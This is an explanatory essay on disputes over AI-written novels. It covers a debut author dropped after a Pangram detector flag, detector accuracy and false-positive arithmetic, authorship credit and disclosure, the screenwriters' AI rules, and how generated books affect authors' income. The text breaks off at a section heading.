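Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent in November 2026 because of a detector result. Her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, was on offer to publishers in several countries when a British publisher told her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, that the detector Pangram Pro had found signs of AI generation in it. Friedman says the publisher was reportedly Cornerstone, part of Penguin Random House UK, and that the parent company is open about using AI detection.

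O'Keefe explained her decision in a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted from an entertainment newsletter. She had asked Mertens about AI before taking her on, and Mertens had said categorically that she hadn't used it. Their agreement prohibited using AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run portions of the book through two other detectors, Grammarly's and Winston's, and both had classified them as human-written. Mertens gave her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe still dropped her "out of an abundance of caution", suspended all deals and promised to unwind those already agreed.

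Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals included a two-book agreement with the German publisher Ullstein and offers in the Netherlands and Italy, and that Mertens is taking legal advice. She told the trade press that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026).

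Mertens admits to using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denies that a language model had any part in writing her prose. One detector, Pangram, flagged the book, while two others passed portions of it. Nobody has published the Pangram report, so outsiders don't know whether it flagged a few paragraphs or most of the text. If the allegation of AI prose is true, she also broke her agreement and misled her agent, but there is no separate evidence of concealment.

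In the letter, O'Keefe writes of a "significant question-mark" over the novel and doesn't claim to have proved anything. But O'Keefe also writes that Pangram's results contradict Mertens's account, which is correct only if Pangram was right.

### How well detectors work

Early detectors deserved their bad reputation. In January 2023 OpenAI released one that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. The company withdrew it within months. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Weixin Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors labelled, on average, 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Many early tools treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable words.

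Pangram has done much better in independent tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, University of Chicago, 2025) compared it with GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector on several kinds of text, including excerpts from novels. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It was also the only one of the four that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing more AI text. In the imitation contest run by Chakrabarty and colleagues, it caught 97% of the passages by prompted models, although it misses most text from fine-tuned models.

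Friedman thinks most complaints about detectors come from outdated information, or from people who haven't tried the paid version of Pangram on more than a couple of thousand words. The tests broadly support her, but Jabarian and Imas used English texts, and Orélien wrote in French. The study also compared human texts with generated ones, whereas a disputed novel may be a human draft that software has partly reworded. Both the models and the detectors have changed since 2025.

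Some people are also good at spotting AI prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested readers who often use language models for writing. A majority vote of five such readers misjudged only one of 300 articles. This gives some support to stylistic evidence like Bory's, but the articles were non-fiction, and the result doesn't show how skilled a stranger on Reddit is. In Mark Lawrence's test, the public did no better than chance.

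A detector's result is also hard to dispute. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers who say editors' tools wrongly flagged their work are left wondering what triggered the result. A score gives an author much less to argue with than a critic's objection to a row of similes, because the critic can point to the similes and the author can defend them or show that she has always written that way.

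### What a flag means among 1,000 manuscripts

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag some human authors. Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 manuscripts, 200 of which contain AI text, with a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector flags 180 manuscripts correctly and 8 of the other 800 wrongly, so about one in 23 of its flags is a mistake.

If only 20 manuscripts contain AI text, the detector catches 18 of them and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 980. More than a third of the flagged authors are innocent, although the detector is as accurate as before.

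The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. For Pangram, it uses the 97% detection rate from the imitation contest and the 0.5% ceiling on false alarms from the Chicago test, so the actual number of wrongly flagged authors may be lower than the table shows.

| Detector | Manuscripts with AI text | Caught | Authors wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (90%, 1%) | 200 | 180 | 8 | 4% |
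| Illustration (90%, 1%) | 20 | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| Pangram (97%, 0.5%) | 200 | 194 | 4 | 2% |
| Pangram (97%, 0.5%) | 20 | 19 | 5 | 20% |
| OpenAI's 2023 tool (26%, 9%) | 200 | 52 | 72 | 58% |
| OpenAI's 2023 tool (26%, 9%) | 20 | 5 | 88 | 94% |

Pangram advertises a far lower false alarm rate, about one in 10,000. At that rate, a publisher that scanned 10,000 human-written manuscripts would wrongly accuse about one author. At the 0.5% ceiling, it would wrongly accuse about 50. The risk to authors therefore depends on which figure is closer to the true rate for novels.

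The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on which manuscripts the publisher scans. An open submissions pile may contain a lot of generated fiction. *Wild Horse Country* came from an agent who had questioned the author and put a ban on AI in her contract, and books vetted this way probably include fewer generated ones. The same flag is therefore weaker evidence against an agented novel than against an unsolicited one. On the other hand, a book that already worries experienced readers is more likely to be generated, even before anyone scans it.

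O'Keefe's two clean results are weaker evidence in Mertens's favor than they seem. If each detector caught 60% of AI manuscripts and their errors were independent, 16% would get past both, and more would if the detectors tended to miss the same ones. She also tested only portions of the text, which may not have been the ones Pangram flagged.

All these figures assume one test per manuscript, but the measured rates come from much shorter texts. A 90,000-word novel contains 300 passages of 300 words. With a 0.5% chance of error on each, a wholly human novel would get one or two wrong flags on average, and 78% of such novels would get at least one. An editor should therefore ignore a single flagged passage, but ten or more would almost never occur by chance.

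That last step assumes that the errors are independent, but within one author's work they may not be. If something in her style sets off the detector in chapter 1, it will probably do so again in chapter 20. Pangram's more detailed reports can help. Friedman describes how Pangram may label the first seven paragraphs of a chapter human, the next eighteen AI-written and the last one human. A writer's own habits usually run through the whole book, so such abrupt changes suggest pasted text more strongly than evenly scattered flags do.

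Even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI. A model may have drafted the passage or smoothed sentences she had written. In the second case, she might sincerely deny using AI because she thinks of the software as a grammar checker. Whether or not this describes Mertens, an agent needs to rule it out before concluding that a client has lied.

### Whether drafts and notes can clear an author

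Many writers were outraged that eleven drafts counted for less than a score. Friedman argues that such material proves little or nothing, because writers who revise with AI give it to the model. The model's help is more useful when a novelist's notes are better. In the version of the harbour novel that began as 60,000 words of her own, the writer would have years of authentic papers even though AI generated most of the book's final sentences.

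Friedman therefore advises writers not to create a paper trail they wouldn't otherwise have. She adds that drafts can harm a writer, since Boréal found its evidence against Orélien in early versions of his manuscript.

Kate McKean, an American literary agent, takes the opposite view. When writers ask how to prove that AI didn't write their books, McKean (2026), in *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, replies, "Don't use AI to write your book; that's how you prove it." She says that anyone who writes on a computer already has proof in the time stamps and version history. In her first answer, she confuses being innocent with being able to show it, and Mertens's problem is showing it. Her second answer is better, because a version history differs from a folder of drafts.

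Eleven drafts don't show what happened between them. A detailed version history can show whether sentences grew a few words at a time, with false starts and deletions, or 900 words appeared in one second. The harbour novelist's history would contain ninety large blocks of pasted text. She could hide this by retyping them, but typing 85,500 words at 40 words a minute takes about 36 hours, and the new history would look oddly smooth unless she also faked the hesitation. Some people would do that for a large advance, but most probably wouldn't think of it before they came under suspicion.

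Friedman's use of Orélien also has a problem. If signs of AI in somebody's early files count against him, their absence must count at least a little in another writer's favour. How much depends on how often people who use AI leave such signs. Clean files would be strong evidence of innocence if nine in ten did, but almost worthless if only one in ten did. Nobody in these disputes has produced a figure. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that clean files prove little than the claim that they prove nothing.

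Drafts also failed to settle the dispute over Jerry Falade's first crime novel. The SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) recounts how he won a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million after fourteen publishers bid for the novel. In late July his agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI and indicating that his account had changed in some respects. Falade maintains that the story, structure and voice are his, and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. Messages to friends are harder to fake afterwards than drafts because other people hold copies, but a message about a plot twist doesn't show who later worded the chapter.

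Drafts are most useful in answering a specific charge. If a detector flags chapter 12, but a dated draft from before ChatGPT's release contains the same sentences, the detector is wrong. If the flagged sentences first appear complete in the ninth draft, the author can explain where they came from. Friedman imagines a similar approach, in which an editor asks a writer how she used AI instead of whether she did. A writer can answer that question honestly without losing everything, at least if the editor accepts some uses.

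McKean says that 99.9% of agents won't run submissions through Pangram. If she suspected a stranger of using AI, she would reject the manuscript, probably even if it was great. If she suspected a client, she would reread the book and then talk to the author. Her approach avoids public accusations, but a newcomer she wrongly suspects loses the chance to work with her and never learns why, so can't offer drafts as evidence.

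Courts could get better evidence than any agent has. In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery, and these might include chat logs and account records. Friedman says no lawsuits seem to have followed these scandals, and lists the expense and the bruising discovery process among the likely reasons. Chat logs might help an author with nothing to hide, but they can't show that she had no second account or never ran a model on her own computer.

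### Word processors that write

File metadata avoids some weaknesses of detectors because it records what software did, while detectors infer this from style. But metadata describes the file as a whole rather than each sentence. A program's name in the metadata can mean that the program created the document, converted it or checked its spelling, and people other than the author also handle manuscripts. If Ballard's account is right, her acquaintance's tools might have left traces in files that carried her name.

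The science fiction novelist John Scalzi worries that AI built into word processors will make the record of who wrote what less clear. A writer once had to open a separate program and paste its text into her manuscript. A word processor with built-in AI can finish a sentence, rephrase a paragraph or draft a page in the same window where she types. The version history might show a new sentence without showing whether she typed it or accepted it, and after a year she may not remember.

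McKean's rule of thumb is to allow roughly what Microsoft Word could do in 1999. She doesn't count the built-in spelling and grammar check as generative AI, but she does count asking a chatbot for editorial feedback. Her submission form asks about AI use, and anyone who answers yes can't submit. The rule is easy to remember, but writers have to know which features of a modern program existed in 1999. When a novelist clicks on a blue underline, the software may add a missing comma or a new clause, and it presents both as corrections.

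Word processors could label generated text as it enters a document, so that the document's history would show which sentences the writer typed and which she accepted. This would address part of Scalzi's worry, and Mertens could have used such a record if it supported her. The labels would still miss anything retyped from another screen. Without them, a general trace of AI in a file will become less informative as more programs include AI features, because correcting spelling and generating every chapter may both leave one.

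## Credit and disclosure

Even if the harbour novelist kept a perfect record of every generated sentence, she would still have to decide whose name goes on the cover, whether to disclose the model's part, and to whom. Stephen Marche published *Death of an Author* under an invented name and publicly explained how he had made it. The harbour novelist could use her own name and describe the model's part in an afterword, or describe it only to her publisher and let readers assume she wrote every word.

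A publisher has to know which rights it is buying, a prize jury has to know whether the book is eligible, and a reader mostly wants to know whose writing she is reading. Amazon has collected declarations of AI use without showing them to customers, whereas SFWA's first Nebula rule would have published such declarations with the ballot. A novelist can therefore be open with her publisher about using AI and still mislead the people who buy the book.

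### What readers are owed

By convention, the name on a novel's cover is the name of the person who wrote it. A buyer who relies on that convention is misled about who wrote the harbour novel, even if she enjoys it. This also affects what she thinks she is buying, since people in the labelling experiments rated the same writing lower when they believed a model was involved. A writer who keeps quiet about using a model because readers would mind has more or less conceded that its use matters to them.

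A novelist who puts her name on the cover is telling readers that she wrote the book, so they have more right to know who wrote it than to know other facts they care about. Some would like to know her politics, or whether she wrote the book only to pay off a debt, but she has made no claim about those and needn't tell them.

Opponents of disclosure reply that publishing has never applied the convention strictly. Celebrities sign novels written by unnamed ghostwriters, and editors rewrite sentences without appearing on the title page. This is a good answer to anyone who accepts undisclosed ghostwriting and objects only to the undisclosed use of models. But it doesn't show that either practice is honest, and a person could consistently want both ghostwriters and models named on the title page. The comparison with editors works for a model that tidied a few hundred sentences, but not for one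 that supplied 85,500 of a novel's 90,000 words, because an editor who contributed that much would be a ghostwriter.

The other main objection to disclosure is that it brings abuse. James Yu received death threats for promoting a tool that drafts novels, and a writer who admits to using one may reasonably fear the same. That is a strong reason not to force her to tell the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from her publisher, who is unlikely to threaten her and whose contract with her depends on whether she used one.

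### Whom people name when a model writes for them

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* describes a July 2022 study, run before ChatGPT's release, in which 30 people were asked to produce postcards from New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard unaided, edited up to 30 words of a generated one, chose another from three generated versions, and was simply given a fourth. They then filled in an empty box for the author's name and used a sliding scale to say whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

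People felt much less ownership of all three generated postcards than of the one they had written. Yet for each generated card, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author or co-author, and most of the others signed as if they had written it. Editing didn't clearly increase their sense of ownership, although 30 words could be 15% to 30% of a postcard, a larger share than the 5% of her book that the harbour novelist changed. People felt no more in control when they chose from three versions than when they received one.

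The second study, in December 2022, involved 96 people and compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Each participant received two postcards, one supposedly written by an AI and the other by a person called Sasha. Sasha didn't exist, and GPT-3 had generated both postcards. This time participants picked the authors from a list.

| Study | How people declared the author | Supposed writer | Named the writer |
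|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Empty box | AI | 6 or 7 of 30 |
| December 2022 | List of options | AI | 71 of 96 |
| December 2022 | List of options | Sasha | 79 of 96 |

People were more willing to credit Sasha, but only by eight participants. The researchers report a test statistic of 31.92 for the difference, but the statistic can't exceed 8 when the same 96 people answer both questions and the totals differ by eight. The preference for crediting a human is plausible, but this experiment is modest evidence for it.

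*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by He and colleagues in which people consistently gave a model less credit than a human partner for its part in a shared text. It also cites an experiment in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the story, although this effect levelled off as the prompt neared the length of the story.

The participants' comments help explain why Sasha did better. One said of human ghostwriters that "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?", and others mentioned intellectual property. Those who wanted people to declare AI help talked about transparency instead. Naming a ghostwriter both acknowledges that person's work and informs the reader, but if a model has no feelings to hurt, naming it serves only to inform the reader.

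Writing a postcard is very different from writing a novel, and no participant risked losing a book deal. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) used a scenario closer to publishing. They asked 602 people to judge an author who had received low, medium or high levels of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. Participants thought more help weakened the author's claim to authorship, regardless of whether a person or an AI had given it. This is roughly what Brandon Sanderson's argument about commissioning would predict.

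The participants did, however, give a human helper more credit than an AI that did the same amount of work. This suggests that when a model helps, some of the credit the author loses goes to nobody, although the ratings weren't shares of a fixed total. Participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help, which is awkward for campaigners who want AI use labelled but don't object to anonymous ghostwriters.

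### The screenwriters' rule

American screenwriters have protected their credits from AI without having to settle who authors AI-generated text. Film and television writers' pay depends on credit. The first writer of a script normally earns more than someone hired to revise it, and credited writers receive further payments, called residuals, when a programme is shown again. Writers feared that a studio would generate a bad script and then hire one of them to fix it at the lower rate.

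The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won contract protections against this in 2023 after a 148-day strike, as the Los Angeles Times' *What’s really inside the Hollywood writers’ deal?* (2023) recounts. WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the union's eastern branch, explains that under the contract AI isn't a writer, so its output can't be "literary material", the term for the writing the contract covers. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished generated script, the script doesn't count as assigned material when the studio calculates her pay, or as source material when credits are decided. She is the first writer, however much text the script already contained. The generated script also can't disqualify her from the separated rights, which the contract reserves for a script's originator.

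The WGA (2023) also told members that they may use AI if the company consents, but that no company can require them to. Companies must tell a writer when material they give her is AI-generated. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a WGA guide for members, says this includes AI-generated notes on her script.

This rule treats test case 5 very differently from Amazon's. Under Amazon's rule, a novelist who rewrites a generated draft must declare her book as AI-generated, while under this one, a screenwriter who rewrites a studio's generated draft gets credit as if the draft had never existed. That credit is generous if she changes only a tenth of the draft. The rule protects her income but doesn't give viewers an accurate account of who worded the dialogue. The studio has to disclose the generated draft only to the writer, so the audience may never learn that a model was involved.

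Film contracts also price a story separately from a script. Under the WGA (2026) agreement, the base for calculating residuals on an expensive streaming programme of about an hour is $12,159 for the story, $21,058 for the script and $30,398 for both. The base for someone credited only with the story is therefore 40% of the full amount. The harbour novelist's outline might earn a story credit in television, but a novel's title page usually has no place for one.

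Members ratified the new agreement in April 2026 with 90% of the vote, and it runs until May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, it keeps all the 2023 protections. The only change to the AI article concerns training. A company must now notify the union if it is paid to license members' scripts to an outside firm for training a commercial, publicly available model that creates new material. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The words "if any" mean that writers aren't guaranteed payment, and the clause doesn't cover a studio that trains a model within its own corporate group.

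The credit rule may have had few real tests. After meeting with every major studio, the union had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to generate scripts, according to its magazine, Written By.

Novelists can't simply copy this solution. Studio writers are usually employees who bargain through a union. Novelists are self-employed and license their books one at a time, and American competition law limits how far self-employed people can agree on terms together. Novelists rely instead on petitions and individual contracts. NPR's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) reports that many contracts now include clauses meant to keep books out of training data. NPR contacted the five publishers named in the petition, and one replied by NPR's deadline.

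The rule would also fit novels badly. It covers a company that gives generated text to a writer, but in most disputes over novels, publishers suspect the writer of submitting it. Studios own the copyright in scripts, so a studio bears the loss if part of a script has no protection. A novelist, however, usually keeps her copyright and promises her publisher that it is valid. A clause that ignored the model's contribution could preserve her credit and royalties, but it couldn't give the publisher exclusive rights in sentences that copyright doesn't protect.

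A narrower version could still help her. A publisher that generated a plot or a first chapter and hired a novelist to finish the book could promise her the fee and credit of a sole author. It could also promise to tell her when editorial notes came from a model. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously that large publishers were forcing AI tools into the workflow, which had led to invented quotations. These authors would presumably welcome some disclosure from their publishers.

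### Thirteen writers and a Google study

In August 2026, thirteen writers faced backlash over a public record of their work with AI. Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* reports that Google recruited them in spring 2022, under strict nondisclosure agreements, to try an experimental writing tool called Wordcraft. Wordcraft resembled a word processor with a chatbot at the side and ran on LaMDA, one of Google's early language models. Each writer had eight weeks to produce a short story, using as much or as little of the model's text as they liked, and at least one used none. Google then published the stories with a research paper.

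On August 6, 2026, the author Lily Lachance, who calls herself an "anti-gen-AI absolutist", posted a link to the project on Bluesky. She accused the thirteen of helping to legitimise a "plagiarism machine" and said she would never read them again. Other users circulated lists of their names, one headed "The 'authors' who have betrayed all Creatives", and some threatened to boycott their books. The thirteen included Ken Liu and the bestselling novelist Robin Sloan.

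Several of the writers issued statements within hours. Eugenia Triantafyllou said that she hadn't known Google had trained the model on copyrighted material, that she had never used AI to write her stories, and that she had come to hate language models. Wole Talabi said the project had left him with a deep hatred of them. Their critics pointed to Google's paper, which reported that several participants had worried about where the suggestions came from. One participant, Allison Parrish, had searched the web for the model's sentences to check that they weren't copied.

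That passage shows that some of the thirteen had doubts, but it doesn't show that all of them understood how the model worked. The novelist Vajra Chandrasekera thought joining had been a mistake but didn't hold it against anyone who no longer supported AI. Lincoln Michel recalled that most people weren't paying attention to language models in 2022, and that some serious authors were openly interested in them.

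The critics objected mainly to the help the writers had given Google, so the writers weren't being punished only for disclosing how they wrote a book. Engadget also reports boycott threats but doesn't mention lost sales. But the lists didn't distinguish writers who had kept pages of generated text from those who had kept none. They included everyone whose participation was on record, so a novelist who had privately drafted a book with a chatbot would not have appeared. Any novelist who saw this had a reason to avoid leaving a record of using AI.

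### When silence pays

Suppose that admitting she used the model would cost the harbour novelist $5,000 through lost sales and a lower advance, and that being exposed after denying it would cost her $50,000. If the chance of exposure is 4%, denying it has an expected cost of $2,000, which is $3,000 less than the cost of admitting it. Denial is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure is less than the cost of admitting, which in her case means a chance below 10%.

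A rule that punishes writers for admitting they used a model can remove the honest ones and leave those who hid it. For example, a prize might receive 1,000 entries, 200 of them by writers who used a model. If half of those 200 say so and the jury disqualifies them, the share of entries written with a model falls from 20% to 11%. The organisers may count that as a success, but every remaining writer who used a model hid it, and next year some of the disqualified writers will hide it too. Coral Hart already advises other writers not to disclose their use of AI.

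AI labels also give writers more to gain from concealing their use of AI. If readers get used to seeing labels on novels by writers who disclose it, they will start to assume that a novel without one was written by a human.

How often writers who don't disclose their use of AI get caught depends on how they used it. A publisher that scans every manuscript with Pangram would probably catch most novels drafted by an ordinary prompted model, so staying silent would be very risky for the harbour novelist. It would be much less risky if she had fine-tuned the model on her earlier books, because Pangram misses most text of that kind. If she had taken only her plot from a model, as in case 3, there would be no generated wording to detect. Under the Nebula rule of December 2025, writers are asked about this kind of use and disqualified if they admit it, so the rule depends almost entirely on their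 honesty.

### Making honesty cheaper

A graded statement would at least separate uses that a yes-or-no question lumps together. The harbour novelist's statement might read, "Story and final edit by the author; chapters drafted by a language model from her outline." A crime writer in case 2 could put, "The author consulted a chatbot about plot problems and wrote all the text." *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* suggests adapting CRediT, a scheme scientific papers use to list who did what. Participants in the experiment by Formosa and colleagues adjusted their judgements to the amount of help, which gives some reason for optimism.

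The design of the form also matters. In one study, about 20% of people named the AI when given an empty box. In another, about 70% did when given a list that included it. The studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole gap. Still, a publisher that wants to know whether authors used AI should ask about specific uses rather than wait for authors to raise the subject.

Even a sincere disclosure can be wrong. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always recognise. A novelist may remember inventing the harbourmaster but forget that the model decided how long he lies. The wording of a disclosure can also affect who gets credit. *What Makes Creation Human?* describes a finding that people gave the artist less credit and the developer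 more when the AI was presented as an autonomous agent, even though the artist had made the final selection. Readers may therefore form different opinions of a writer depending on whether the disclosure says "drafted by Claude" or "drafted using Claude", even if the work was the same.

Even a complete record of how a novelist used AI cannot determine how much credit she should lose. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that this depends on the norms of the setting. Thriller readers might not mind a disclosure statement that would end a literary novelist's career.

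Protecting writers who disclose their use of AI would directly strengthen the incentive to be honest. A publisher could promise that a writer who describes her use of AI when she submits a book risks only a refusal or a revised contract, and that it will keep her answer confidential if it turns the book down. Disclosure would then be less risky, while lying would remain a breach of contract with the same consequences if discovered. A prize could similarly rule on a described use before the deadline, so that nobody publicly loses a nomination for answering truthfully. Neither the publisher nor the prize could protect a writer from a boycott once readers saw the disclosure.

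Publishers would be more persuasive if they disclosed their own uses of AI. In *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026) complains that publishers can use AI for marketing copy, rejection letters and editing, while a writer faces a scandal because a detector flags her prose. She also argues that suspicion falls on Black writers when they succeed. Testing that would require counting who gets accused and who doesn't. If she is right, confidential disclosure won't help much, because people will suspect some writers whatever they declare.

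If the law required disclosure, honest writers would no longer put themselves at a disadvantage by choosing to disclose. The WGAE endorsed a 2023 Senate bill that would require labels on any content made with AI. Applied literally to novels, a duty that broad would put the same label on a spell-checked manuscript and the harbour novel, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. A narrower duty could cover only books whose text is mostly generated, which detectors are also most likely to find. Enforcement would still require proof, and a court should not fine anyone on a Pangram score alone.

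Lawmakers would also have to explain why a novelist must name a model that wrote her chapters but not a person who did. The best available reason is scale. A ghostwriter takes months to write a novel and a model can draft one in a weekend, so undeclared generated books could become far more common than ghostwritten ones ever were. But a reader deceived by a single book has much the same complaint whether a person or a model wrote it.

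## The effect on writers' income and the book market

Novelists who never use ChatGPT can still lose income to people who do. Their books compete for readers with novels that contain AI-drafted chapters, whether or not anyone discloses this, and a model can draft another competing novel in a weekend.

Generative AI can reduce writers' income in several ways. It makes books cheaper to produce, so more titles compete for the same readers and the average book sells fewer copies. A company that would have hired a ghostwriter can generate the book instead. When a platform pays authors from a shared fund based on pages read, each page a subscriber reads in a generated book slightly reduces other authors' shares.

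A lost commission can cost a writer a whole fee, and the loss doesn't appear in sales figures. If authors who now hire teams of ghostwriters switch to AI models, the same number of books may appear under the same names, but the ghostwriters will lose that work.

### What a generated novel costs

In their 2025 imitation contest, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon estimated that fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating text with it cost a median of $81. They calculated that this was 99.7% less than a professional writer's typical pay, which implies a fee of about $27,000.

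The researchers acknowledge that the $81 leaves out the human work of turning raw output into a publishable book. It also leaves out most of the planning. At the ratio of plan to prose in their sample brief, a 90,000-word novel would need a plan of roughly 68,000 words, which a person or another model would have to write. The figure also excludes a cover, advertising and any payment to the author whose books trained the model. Even if all this made the book twenty times as expensive, it would cost $1,620, or 6% of the human fee.

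### How Kindle Unlimited divides its money

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's subscription service, which lets readers borrow as many of its books as they like. Authors who join agree to sell the ebook only through Amazon, which pays them for each page subscribers read. Amazon says these payments totaled $67.0 million for June 2026. It doesn't announce a rate per page, but Written Word Media, a book marketing company, used authors' sales reports to calculate an American rate of 0.43 cents for June 2025. At that rate, $67.0 million would cover about 15.6 billion pages, and an author would earn $1.72 when a subscriber finished a 400-page novel.

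If subscribers read 3 billion more pages and Amazon added nothing to the fund, the rate would fall to 0.36 cents. Every author would earn 16% less per page, including those whose readers hadn't changed their habits.

This calculation assumes that generated books make people read more. If subscribers instead read for the same number of hours, and 3 billion of the existing 15.6 billion pages are now in generated books, all the other authors together lose 19% of their income even though the rate doesn't change. A steady rate therefore doesn't show that human authors' income is safe. This second case is probably closer to what happens, because readers have limited time.

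The rate has been fairly steady. The page totals in the table are rough estimates, made by dividing the worldwide fund by the American rate, although Amazon pays different rates in other countries. Packer uses the same method in *Kindle Unlimited October 2022 KDP Select Fund edges up while readership rises* and calls his results "entirely unofficial".

| Month | Fund | US rate per page | Estimated pages read |
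|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $43.4 million | 0.458 cents | 9.5 billion |
| June 2023 | $47.0 million | 0.404 cents | 11.6 billion |
| June 2024 | $52.7 million | 0.432 cents | 12.2 billion |
| June 2025 | $58.1 million | 0.430 cents | 13.5 billion |

Between June 2022 and June 2025, the estimated number of pages rose by 43% and the fund by 34%, so the rate fell by 6%. It was slightly lower still in June 2017, at 0.42 cents, more than five years before ChatGPT. Inflation has made each cent worth less since then, but the rate hasn't collapsed. Amazon decides how much to pay in each month, and it seems to have added enough to keep the rate from falling far. (The June 2026 total may not be strictly comparable, because Amazon now labels it "author earnings" and not a fund.)

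### Coral Hart's business

Hart makes money from books that each sell too few copies to support most novelists. In 2025 she published more than 200 romances, which together sold around 50,000 copies and earned her six figures, according to a New York Times report that Currier quotes. Holloway, who presents a self-publishing news podcast, puts the average at roughly 250 copies a title. Hart's system can generate a book in less than an hour, but a novelist who spent six months on a book that sold 250 copies would need another job.

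By October 2026 she had 371 titles. Wilkins (2026) calculates in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* that she had averaged a book every 1.75 days since February 2025. She has put her earnings from these books at "high six figures", or roughly $2,000 each. But in the AFP interview that The Straits Times republished, she said she had earned more than $1 million in 2026 alone and had sold over a million books.

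These figures are hard to reconcile. If she sold 50,000 copies in 2025, she would have had to sell another 950,000 in about ten months to reach a million, unless her total includes free downloads or the several dozen books she wrote without AI. They are all her own estimates, and it isn't clear whether she has deducted spending on software, advertising and proofreading. Still, even $2,000 is excellent pay for a day's work, though few people could live on it for six months.

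Hart also sells her method. The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market* reports that she has coached more than 1,600 people through her business, Plot Prose, though AFP says she has trained several hundred. Her writing software cost $80 to $250 a month, according to the Times report. Five hundred subscribers at the lowest price would bring in $480,000 a year, so the software could eventually earn about as much as her novels. Aftermath, a news site, points out that Hart has a financial interest in predicting that readers will stop caring about AI.

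Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* reports that Hart asked the Times who would win the race if she could generate a book in a day and another writer needed six months. Her speed helps her meet what she describes as Amazon's preference for a new book at least once a month, but that advantage shrinks as more people produce books as quickly. If 1,600 students each published ten romances a year, they would add 16,000 titles a year to the market where she sells her own.

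Hart also says she discloses her use of AI only when a sales platform requires it, and hides it from readers of her current pen names because the stigma is still strong. Entangled Text reports that she advises other authors to do the same. Elizabeth Ann West, co-founder of a press that publishes only AI-generated novels, told the Times, "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* notes that West's own books carry a disclaimer on Amazon. Neither Hart nor West has published figures comparing sales of the same book with and without a disclosure.

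### How many self-published novels contain AI text

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how far generated text has spread. The team includes all three researchers from the imitation contest. They took self-published genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, removed titles that had sold almost nothing, and drew a random sample of 15,000, balanced by genre and release date. Of these, 14,419 had usable sales records.

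The researchers obtained the full text of every book, split it into chapters and ran the chapters through the detector Pangram, which divides text into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages that Pangram didn't label as human-written. They then matched the scores to daily sales data supplied by one of the five biggest publishers. The table covers each book's pre-orders and about its first three months on sale.

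| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A fifth of the books had substantial AI text by this measure, but they made up only 10% of the top-selling 5%. Although the 25% threshold is arbitrary, 15% of the books would still exceed a 50% threshold. None of the books in the sample included a statement on whether it contained AI text.

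The estimate depends on Pangram, whose developers report that version 3.3 wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of generated ones. If each novel had 300 passages and the errors were independent, about 11% of wholly human novels would have at least one passage flagged, so some of the books in the middle row are probably human-written. But chance errors would almost never flag more than a quarter of a novel, so they can't explain the bottom row.

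Pangram must have wrongly flagged well under 0.5% of passages in these books, unless it examined far fewer passages in each than this calculation assumes. At a 0.5% error rate, only about 22% of human novels of that length would have no flags, but 63% of the whole sample had none.

Pangram could also miss some generated books, especially if the author fine-tuned the model. But the score counts every passage not labelled human-written, which could include a person's own sentences after a model has polished them. A book in test case 4 may therefore fall in the same row as one in case 6, so the study doesn't show that a fifth of these authors had a model write the book from an outline.

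*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious reader reviews, cites a much higher estimate from Reimers and Waldfogel, who found AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. The two estimates are not directly comparable. Reimers and Waldfogel tested 1,000-word previews. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly sold, where generated titles may be most common, and their 20% includes only books above the threshold. Counting every book with a flagged passage would raise their figure to 37%, but that is an average over more than three years in which the share was rising.

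### Whether other authors earned less

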